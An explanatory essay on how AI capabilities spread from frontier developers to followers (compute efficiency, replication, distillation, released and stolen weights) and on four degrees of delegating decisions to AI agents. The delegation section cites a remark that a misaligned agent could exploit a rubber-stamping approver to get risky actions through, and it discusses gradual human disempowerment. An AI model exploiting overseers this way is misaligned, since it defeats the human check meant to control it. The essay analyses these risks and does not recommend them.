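# The spread of advanced AI to many developers, and whether AI could come to run economies, governments and armed forces

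## What counts as AI spreading, and what counts as AI running something?

Advanced AI proliferates when abilities that one developer reached first spread to other developers, to users, and to organisations that come to depend on them. A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the leading general-purpose systems. Over a billion people a week use conversational AI, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Developers now also sell systems that take actions, such as writing and running software, placing orders and moving money. This raises the question of whether AI systems could end up making most of the decisions that economies, governments and armed forces depend on.

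People use the terms "spread" and "run by AI" loosely. "Spread" can refer to more people building AI or to more people using it, and "run by AI" can mean anything from a credit-scoring formula to a machine dictatorship.

### Training, running and copying a model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to process inputs. To find good values for the weights, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A further round of training, which uses less computing power and more human labour, then makes the raw model useful. This account comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote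 for policymakers. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that money buys compute, the computing power used to train a model and, later, to run it.

Using a trained model once takes far less computing power than training it. The chips run a question through the model's weights to produce an answer, and the weights don't change. Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the longer they work, the more computing power they use. A company that serves millions of people needs data centres even if it never trains a model.

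Training an advanced model is expensive, but the result is a file, and the cost of copying that file doesn't depend on the cost of training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Whoever receives the disk doesn't need the training data, the chip cluster or the engineers. Running the largest models does require a server full of specialised chips, but anyone can rent one by the hour.

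Much therefore depends on whether the developer releases the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and offers access through its own service, where it can watch for misuse, refuse requests and cut off customers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Such a model is not fully open, because without the training data others can adapt it but cannot rebuild it. The United Nations panel rates the developer's power to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models, since others can retrain them for malicious purposes, and as "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an analysis of open-weight policy, notes that a release cannot be undone. Having their own copy of the weights also appeals to hospitals and ministries, which can keep sensitive data on their own machines and need not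 fear that a foreign supplier will withdraw the model.

A capability can spread even if a stronger model's weights stay secret, because a rival can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation.

### Three meanings of "proliferation"

In the narrowest sense, AI spreads when more developers become able to produce a given capability. A capability here means a kind of problem the AI can solve, not its score on some training measure. A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is among the most capable in existence. A follower is a developer that reaches a capability after someone else has.

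*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to show why a leading developer would have followers even if nothing ever leaked. In the model, developers have budgets of different sizes, and better methods and chips let the same money buy a better AI system each year. The biggest spender reaches capability X first. A medium spender can afford X a little later, but by then the biggest spender has used the same improvements to move well past it. X can therefore have spread to other developers for years without those developers having caught up with the leader.

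AI has not spread much if we measure spread by who builds it. The United Nations panel counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91% of these models. Three quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States.

Measured by number of users, AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. But this access can be shallow and revocable, because someone who uses a closed model through an app can do so only as long as the developer keeps their account open.

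The remaining meaning is reliance. An organisation relies on AI when its work would stop, or get much worse, without it. The panel separates this from access. Access determines who could use the technology, whereas adoption means building it into workflows and decisions, which takes skills, usable data, reorganisation and a willingness to bear the cost. Finance gives an idea of the gap. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, surveyed 352 financial firms alongside AI vendors and regulators. Of the firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% described their adoption as advanced, but only 14% regarded it as transformational for their strategy. The firms were describing themselves, so these figures probably overstate their progress. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, commenting on the survey, note that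 just five providers account for over 80% of the foundation models (large general models on which others build products) that respondents use.

A world with five AI developers and a million organisations that depend on AI would be highly proliferated if we count the organisations, but hardly proliferated if we count the developers. The risk that somebody misuses a model depends mostly on who holds its weights. Whether AI comes to run things depends on how much organisations rely on it.

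### Agents, and four degrees of delegation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as software, email or money. It is usually a language model with extra code that gives it a memory, a web browser and permission to use other programs. Definitions differ, as the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) documents. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes "little to no human oversight" part of what an agent is. That seems a mistake, or at least unhelpful, because it combines what a system can do with what people let it do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the two, treating autonomy as a design decision rather than an automatic result of capability. A developer can build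 a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step, and a mediocre agent can run unattended if the task is simple enough.

Delegation means letting an AI system decide or act where a person did so before. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a transfer of authority to carry out tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, holds that proper delegation also assigns responsibility and settles who is accountable for the outcome. In finance, at least, institutions have given AI authority before this has been settled. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility for AI on the financial institution that uses it, but only 18% of the institutions agreed.

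Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation are a similar scale. Feng and colleagues use five levels, while the Cambridge survey uses four, which is enough for most purposes. For example, a small firm might ask its bank for $20,000 to buy a van.

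1. The AI advises. It reads the firm's accounts, estimates the chance of default and recommends a loan at 9%. A loan officer reads the recommendation and decides.
2. The AI acts after a person approves. It sets the rate, writes the contract and prepares the payment, but nothing leaves the bank until the officer agrees.
3. The AI acts while a person can intervene. It grants the loan and pays out on its own. The officer follows the decisions on a screen and can stop one.
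4. The AI acts with nobody watching. It grants the loan, pays out and chases late instalments. People may read the quarterly totals, and someone can presumably switch the whole system off, but no person is in a position to catch this particular loan.

The Cambridge researchers asked 143 AI vendors for the most autonomous setting that their products allow. The limit was advice for 21%, action after approval for 29%, action under supervision for 26%, and full autonomy for 24%. Half of the vendors therefore sell products that can act without prior approval, though the banks that buy them may well use tighter settings. Yet *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not in operation. Both findings can be right, because the vendors have in mind a bounded job, such as monitoring transactions for fraud, while *Defining AI Agents* covers agents in general. The degree of delegation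 describes a decision rather than a machine, since one agent can be limited to advice on mortgages and have full autonomy on overdrafts.

The degrees are also less distinct than the list suggests. Suppose the bank requires approval for every loan and sends its officer 400 of them a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves 72 seconds for each. The bank is formally at the second degree, but in practice the officer is just clicking "yes". Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of agents that ask for approval, and add that a misaligned agent could exploit a bored approver to get risky actions through. Tomašev and colleagues relate the same difficulty to the "span of control" in management theory, which is the number of workers one manager can handle. To stay at the second degree in practice, a bank would need to know how many agents one person can handle,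 and that number will differ from task to task. Programming may already have passed this limit, since the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that the volume and speed of AI-written code make manual review increasingly ineffective.

Whether an action is really supervised depends on whether the officer can still undo it. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending it, executing a trade or deleting a database. If the $20,000 reaches the applicant's account within a second, the officer can't intervene in time to stop the payment.

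Sometimes a second AI checks the first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies. The four degrees measure what people do, so a loan that no person approves or could stop is at the fourth degree, even if several AIs check it and do so better than a tired loan officer would.

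### What it would mean for AI to run the world's systems

In these terms, AI runs the global system if most consequential decisions in production, administration and defence are made at the third or fourth degree, where AI systems act and people can at most step in. Such decisions include who gets credit, what a factory makes, whose benefit claim is rejected, and what a drone attacks.

"Most" must be measured by the importance of the decisions, not their number. Software already makes enormous numbers of trivial decisions unsupervised, such as which emails are spam, but that doesn't mean it runs the world. Older automation also differs in kind from AI agents. A bank that rejects applicants by a fixed formula has automated the arithmetic, but people chose the formula. AI agents work from vague instructions in ordinary language, which, as *Babysitting AI Agents* points out, leaves them more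 discretion over how to carry out the task. If a bank's agent must work out what "lend prudently" requires this month, the bank has delegated some of its judgement as well as its paperwork.

AI could meet this definition without machines doing the physical work, so it could run an economy in which most adults still had jobs. In ride-hailing and logistics, software already assigns jobs to drivers and warehouse staff, sets their targets and enforces the rules. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as AI delegating to people.

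AI could run an economy without being a single system or seizing power. No single person runs the world economy today, and millions of managers and officials each run a part of it. AI could run it in the same way, through many agents from competing developers, working for owners with opposed aims, each installed by someone entitled to install it. Those owners might keep a good deal of influence. A board that sets its bank's lending policy and can replace the agent next year has not obviously lost control of the bank, even if no employee has looked at a loan for months. How much such influence matters is a separate question from who makes the decisions.

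The suspected link between the spread of AI and this outcome is competition. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is named after the hypothesis that people could lose influence step by step without any AI seizing power. It describes how a financial firm's AI traders might beat human ones, or a politician's AI adviser might help to win elections, and how rivals would copy these first adopters because they had seen only success. As more organisations get capable AI, each faces more such rivals and finds it harder to keep people in charge of decisions that others have automated. The hypothesis holds only if delegating to AI beats human judgement at the task by enough to outweigh the AI's errors, and if regulators and customers don't punish it. The number of developers may not matter to this competition, because a single developer selling to every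 bank would also make the banks compete in this way. But additional developers make restraint less likely. If autonomy is a design decision, a lone closed developer could refuse to sell the fourth degree to anyone, whereas a developer with competitors can't stop them from selling it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model makes the decision themselves. It would be evidence for the hypothesis if organisations that keep their loan officers lose business to those that don't.

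## How does a capability get from its first developer to others?

Other developers will still reach a frontier developer's capabilities some time later, even if it keeps its weights secure, publishes nothing and retains all its staff, because training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, gives this example and presents a mathematical model of leaders and followers.

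### Why a given capability gets cheaper

Their model treats training as two conversions. A developer spends i dollars. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns those dollars into a number of arithmetic operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips perform more operations per dollar each year, so f_h rises. Researchers also find training methods that waste fewer operations, so f_a rises too. Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word of a text. It can improve gradually for months before a capability, such as three-digit addition, appears abruptly.

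Over time, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, which they call the performance effect. The performance effect keeps the leader ahead, because the leader can also buy the cheaper chips that let a university match the best model of three years ago. In practice the leader does better than this simple model implies, because the biggest spenders have raised their budgets fastest and tend to keep their algorithmic discoveries secret.

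Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper, which matters for organisations that only use AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost falls five- to tenfold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It attributes about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms, after looking only at open models to control for changes in competition and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year, according to *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

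The leader keeps its advantage only while there are useful improvements left to buy. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a more accurate one is now worth almost nothing. At such a performance ceiling, the performance effect stops but the access effect continues, so followers catch up. Judging whether a small firm will repay a van loan may well have a similar ceiling, since some defaults are due to bad luck that no model could predict. If so, every bank will eventually have an AI system that judges these loans equally well.

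A developer that matches the leader on quality may still trail it in the market. If the leader has built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, customers would find it inconvenient to switch, and early profits can fund the growth that brings economies of scale. Pilz, Heim and Brown call these winner-takes-all effects. They also point to fields where performance matters only relative to an opponent's, such as algorithmic trading or litigation. In these fields, a marginally better model can win its user most of the reward, and last year's best model may be nearly worthless even if it is widely available.

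### How long a follower would wait

The model gives no dates, but a little arithmetic supplies them. The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget, that the cost of reaching any given capability falls threefold a year, and that the follower's budget stays fixed. It has to wait until the cost has fallen tenfold:

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

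Most real followers raise their budgets too. The relevant quantity is then effective compute, meaning the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year for leader and follower alike, say because costs fall threefold and both of them quadruple their spending. The follower is then always where the leader was

ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

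ago, or about 11 months. Neither the gap in compute nor the lag ever closes.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (version of 5 November 2026) reports that chip performance per dollar is growing 49% a year and the compute used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. The rate of software progress is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates, as a best guess, that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. On that best guess, the cost of a given capability falls about fifteenfold a year (1.49 × 10), and the leader's effective compute grows about fiftyfold (5 × 10).

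| Assumption | Wait if the follower's budget is fixed | Lag if both grow at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative rates (3× and 12×) | 25 months | 11 months |
| Current rates, software improving 10× a year | 10 months | 7 months |
| Current rates, software improving 2× a year | 25 months | 12 months |
| Current rates, software improving 50× a year | 6 months | 5 months |

Under this formula, the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap. At the current best guess, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be 14 months behind, only twice as long as a developer with a tenth. If the follower's compute grew 2.5-fold a year while the leader's grew fivefold, a tenfold gap would become twentyfold in a year, and the lag would grow from 7 months to 9.

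All of this assumes that every developer's software is equally good. That is false, and the error could go either way. Some innovations help more in larger training runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat its predecessor by a factor of 6.3 in small experiments and by a factor of 26 in experiments thirty times larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales they could explain less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest appears only in large runs, so a small developer would not get it. Epoch AI treats the result with some caution because the researchers extrapolated to a scale 100,000 times larger than their largest experiments.

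Measured lags are nevertheless often shorter than the table suggests, in some cases only a few months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, offers a partial explanation. It distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. For each of a series of scores on a composite of ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), the author measured how quickly the least training compute needed to reach that score fell. The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an interval from 2 to 200. At 20-fold, and with chips also getting cheaper, the follower on a fixed budget would wait 8 months instead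 of 10.

Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* criticized its method. One objected that the result depended on two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but withdrew the point after the author reran the analysis without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold. Other objections were not resolved. Estimates for individual scores ran from twofold to about 30,000-fold, too wide a range for a reliable method, and developers of later models may have tuned them to the benchmarks. Still, the same critic agreed that the older figure of threefold a year was too low for catch-up.

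Catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because once a strong model exists, other developers know that one can be built, may learn how, and can train their own models on its answers. The formula doesn't account for any of these advantages.

### Publication and replication

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that these other routes narrow the gap only if they help followers more than they help the leader. If a technique helps both equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

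The best-documented case is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI announced in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within 7 months, but Meta took 23 months to finish OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3. An attempt to copy it by EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

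Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million in compute and Meta about $1.7 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were $49 million and $6 million, and the core teams had 25 and 11 people. Cottier found that compute was the main obstacle for other developers, costing a typical project about 16 times as much as salaries, followed by expertise. Data and ideas were not much of an obstacle, because data was cheap and most of the ideas were public. More money could also partly make up for less skill. With about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, whereas with $10 million a developer could have afforded some mistakes and needed only about four experienced people.

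DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but according to Cottier, they hadn't realized how useful it would be or how predictably a larger model would bring benefits. They learned this from what OpenAI published. Cottier guesses that another developer would have taken about six months to discover it if OpenAI had not published, with a range of one to 18 months. In the case studies, publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up other developers more than any other factor, including donated compute and free software for large-scale training. Developers could also build on each other's datasets, smaller models and descriptions of methods, a process that Cottier calls a diffusion cascade.

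Leading developers have since come to share much less about their methods. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy has slowed imitation less than one might expect, because knowing that a capability exists can be enough for others to reproduce it. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. According to Epoch AI, the team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several other developers had reasoning models of their own within months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its reasoning model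 R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI of o1's compute.

Replication only partly passes the asymmetry test. Even a follower that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would also make progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the leaders, still use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they have evidently not learned everything they need by copying. Leaders also copy from followers, who tend to publish more. For example, DeepSeek has described its methods in detail, and OpenAI can use them.

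### Movement of staff

Much of what a leading developer knows, especially about what didn't work, never appears in a paper. Researchers take that knowledge with them when they change employers. Pilz, Heim and Brown thought that by 2023 efficiency gains were spreading mainly this way, because the companies had stopped publishing.

People move in both directions, though. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French developer, while academics with very little compute have joined companies that have far more. The leaders also pay better. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about double after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A single departure can help a follower a great deal, but overall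 the leaders may gain more from the movement of staff than they lose.

### Distillation

Distillation is the method most likely to help followers more than leaders, because only a follower has a stronger model to learn from. The follower writes many tasks, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It then trains its own model (the student) to produce the same text. Distillation originally meant training the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the words it produces, which carry less information, but training on them still works well.

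DeepSeek demonstrated this openly with its own model. It retrained several sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions with four options each.

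| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's ability on MATH but lost nearly all of it on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. The compute saved by distillation therefore depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several for GPQA and several hundred or more for MATH. Across a broad range of abilities, it tentatively estimates a several-fold reduction. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, although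 distillation was only part of the method.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies ran over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, based on internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers so that DeepSeek's own model could learn by trial and error. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

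None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Outsiders cannot check the attributions, which rest largely on Anthropic's own account data. The attributions were also useful to Anthropic, which presented the affair as an argument for the American export controls on chips that it had long supported (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee earlier the same month.

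In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios offered no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3. A Moonshot employee, quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge baseless and said that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Ministry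 of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

The 15-day window is good evidence against the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but weak evidence against the claim that it used Claude at all. Anthropic's February accusation concerned earlier Claude models, and a developer can add another model's answers in the last weeks of training, as MiniMax allegedly did. The window may also have been wider. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, says Anthropic restored access to Fable at the end of June, after the US government lifted restrictions on it, so some customers had used the model before then.

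By September Anthropic was making larger claims. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and reports campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. Some of these laboratories allegedly bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude. Uren describes a market for such logs in which resellers give people in China access to American models at 70 to 90% below the official price. Some resellers cover part of the discount by selling the conversations to model developers. Demand from ordinary users keeps this market going, so it would presumably survive even if every laboratory stopped distilling.

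If the attributions are right, distillation could have mattered a great deal for Alibaba and MiniMax but rather little for DeepSeek, judging by the number of tokens each may have collected. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used on the Qwen models. At the same rate, Alibaba's exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would come to 1.5 billion, which is hardly enough to account for a frontier model.

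Distillation also has limits that more data would not remove. A student much smaller than its teacher can't hold everything the teacher has learned, and Epoch AI would be surprised to see one a hundred times smaller with the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do worse in general use than on popular benchmarks, especially on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Imitation alone rarely produces strong reasoning across many kinds of task. For that, developers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to whether its attempts at problems succeed, and a follower still has to pay for this itself. Developers also can't distil a model they can't query, and Anthropic has seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

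### Released and stolen weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Soon after Meta made OPT-175B available to researchers in 2022, more groups had downloaded a GPT-3-like model than had ever trained one. Rethink Priorities estimated that a computer science graduate in the top 1%, who had taken a course on deep learning for language, could after three months of effort run BLOOM, a comparable open model, and generate 150 million words a day for $240 in compute. Meta spent about $6 million in total on compute for OPT. Even the largest practical use of such a model for a year would have cost only about a fifth as much in compute as developing one.

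This route depends on developers choosing to release their models' weights, and developers change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow eventually. Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after the success of DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Since the leading companies rarely release their strongest models' weights, a capability usually spreads this way only after a follower has reached it by some other route and released its own model.

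Someone who stole a leading developer's weights would skip the first step, because they would have its current model immediately, and they could retrain it to remove the safeguards. Pilz, Heim and Brown name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, but they discuss theft as a risk and report no actual case. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of the 2022 case studies because they did not seem to have played a part by then. The thefts Anthropic describes are of credit cards and access keys, which let a thief use a model but not obtain its weights.

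A single theft would also be less useful to a rival developer than to a criminal. The criminal may need only one capability, and would keep it permanently. A developer that was seven months behind would catch up once, then start to fall behind again, because the stolen weights don't include the chips, staff or training methods needed to produce the next model. However, the stolen model would be ideal for training the developer's own models, because the developer could see every output probability and hidden reasoning step, and no supplier could cut off its access.

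### Can these routes make up for a tenfold gap in compute?

Epoch AI argued in an April 2026 essay that these routes narrow the compute gap between leaders and followers but probably don't close it. The gap can be large: Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Followers don't seem to invent new methods faster than leaders, who can afford more experiments and better-paid researchers. Leaders can also copy followers' methods. Economists find that companies benefit from each other's research, but the effects are modest. In one study, a 10% rise in research by similar firms raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. Distillation helps followers specifically, and the author guesses that it shrinks the compute gap by a factor of several, but less than ten. The author calls the evidence limited and says another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning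 models could be an exception.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published in August by SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, makes the best argument on the other side. It divides the history of language models into three eras and compares how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the first era, which began with ChatGPT, they took until July 2024, well over a year. In the second, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match the first version of o1. In the third, the era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6. The catch-up time roughly halved with each era, while the leaders were spending more than ever. On the same tests, Kimi K3 scored above Fable 5 two weeks after Fable 5 went on general sale.

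The third-era figures are weaker evidence against compute being decisive than they seem. They are not far from the 7 months that the formula gives for a tenfold gap with no copying at all, and they are counted from the date of release, though leaders often hold back a finished model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and Cloutier and colleagues consider a delay of 114 days plausible for Fable. Adding 114 days to the third-era figures would bring them to between 8 and 10 months, minus any time the Chinese developers held back their own models. Matching the first model of an era is also a modest goal, because the leaders release a new model every 51 days on average.

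Kimi K3's score is harder to discount, since it puts a follower level with the leaders' current product. The score may still overstate the model's ability, because developers can build training exercises that closely resemble a public benchmark. Cloutier and colleagues report that they still prefer Fable for daily work. Their preference is weak evidence, partly because it reflects the software around the model, but a benchmark score can't replace it. Epoch AI's judgement seems to hold for the whole range of what the best models can do, but not for particular valuable skills such as routine programming, where followers can concentrate their effort and the teacher's answers are easy to collect.

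The leaders could become harder to catch even if the ratio of their compute to their followers' stays the same. Epoch AI expects frontier developers to use their own best models to speed up their research, and the developer with the most chips can run the most copies. Frontier developers may also keep those models in-house for longer. Followers would then have no outputs to distil and no product to study, and they might not know that the capability exists.

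## How far behind the leaders are the others now?

The newest measurement, from December 2026, puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the leading closed models. Other measurements from 2026 range from under two months to about ten. Much of this variation comes from differences in what people tested and how they counted the time.

### Counting backward and forward

A backward lag is the time since the leaders were where the follower is now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates it for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. The first closed model to score as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of benchmarks, was Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag quoted on release day is therefore a minimum,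 because it grows daily until a follower releases a better model.

Two models seldom get identical scores, so the estimated lag depends on which models are compared. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 is 4.4 months behind when compared with the closed model scoring just above it, and 5.3 months behind when compared with the one just below. Trend lines through each country's best scores put China 6.1 months behind the United States.

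A forward lag is the time until a follower reaches today's best model, so it has to be forecast. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In July, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, a lag of 11 months. This was much longer than the backward lag because the American line was rising faster. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have matched Mythos Preview, earlier than predicted. It scored above Fable 5 in Raschka's comparison, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 within a point of Mythos Preview, although the two analysts used different indices. If so, the forward lag would be seven months.

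### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. For this reason, Cloutier and colleagues warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem by putting models and benchmarks on the same scale. It combines over 45 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2*, and a model doesn't need results from all of them.

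The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. With a hypothetical slope of 0.1, a model whose capability is eight points above the difficulty would get 69%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores. The units are arbitrary, and GPT-5 has a score of 150 on this scale.

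The estimates are imprecise. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6 scores 152, with an interval of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 scores 158, with an interval of 155 to 166. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in May, though the model was the same, and its distance from GPT-5 shrank from about six points to three. A gap of seven points in one edition therefore can't be compared directly with a gap of eight in another. A single score also doesn't show how a model's abilities vary by subject, since a model that is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics gets a middling score.

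### The measurements

Epoch AI has used the index to measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version that covers only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes a visual test in which models reason about 60 photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

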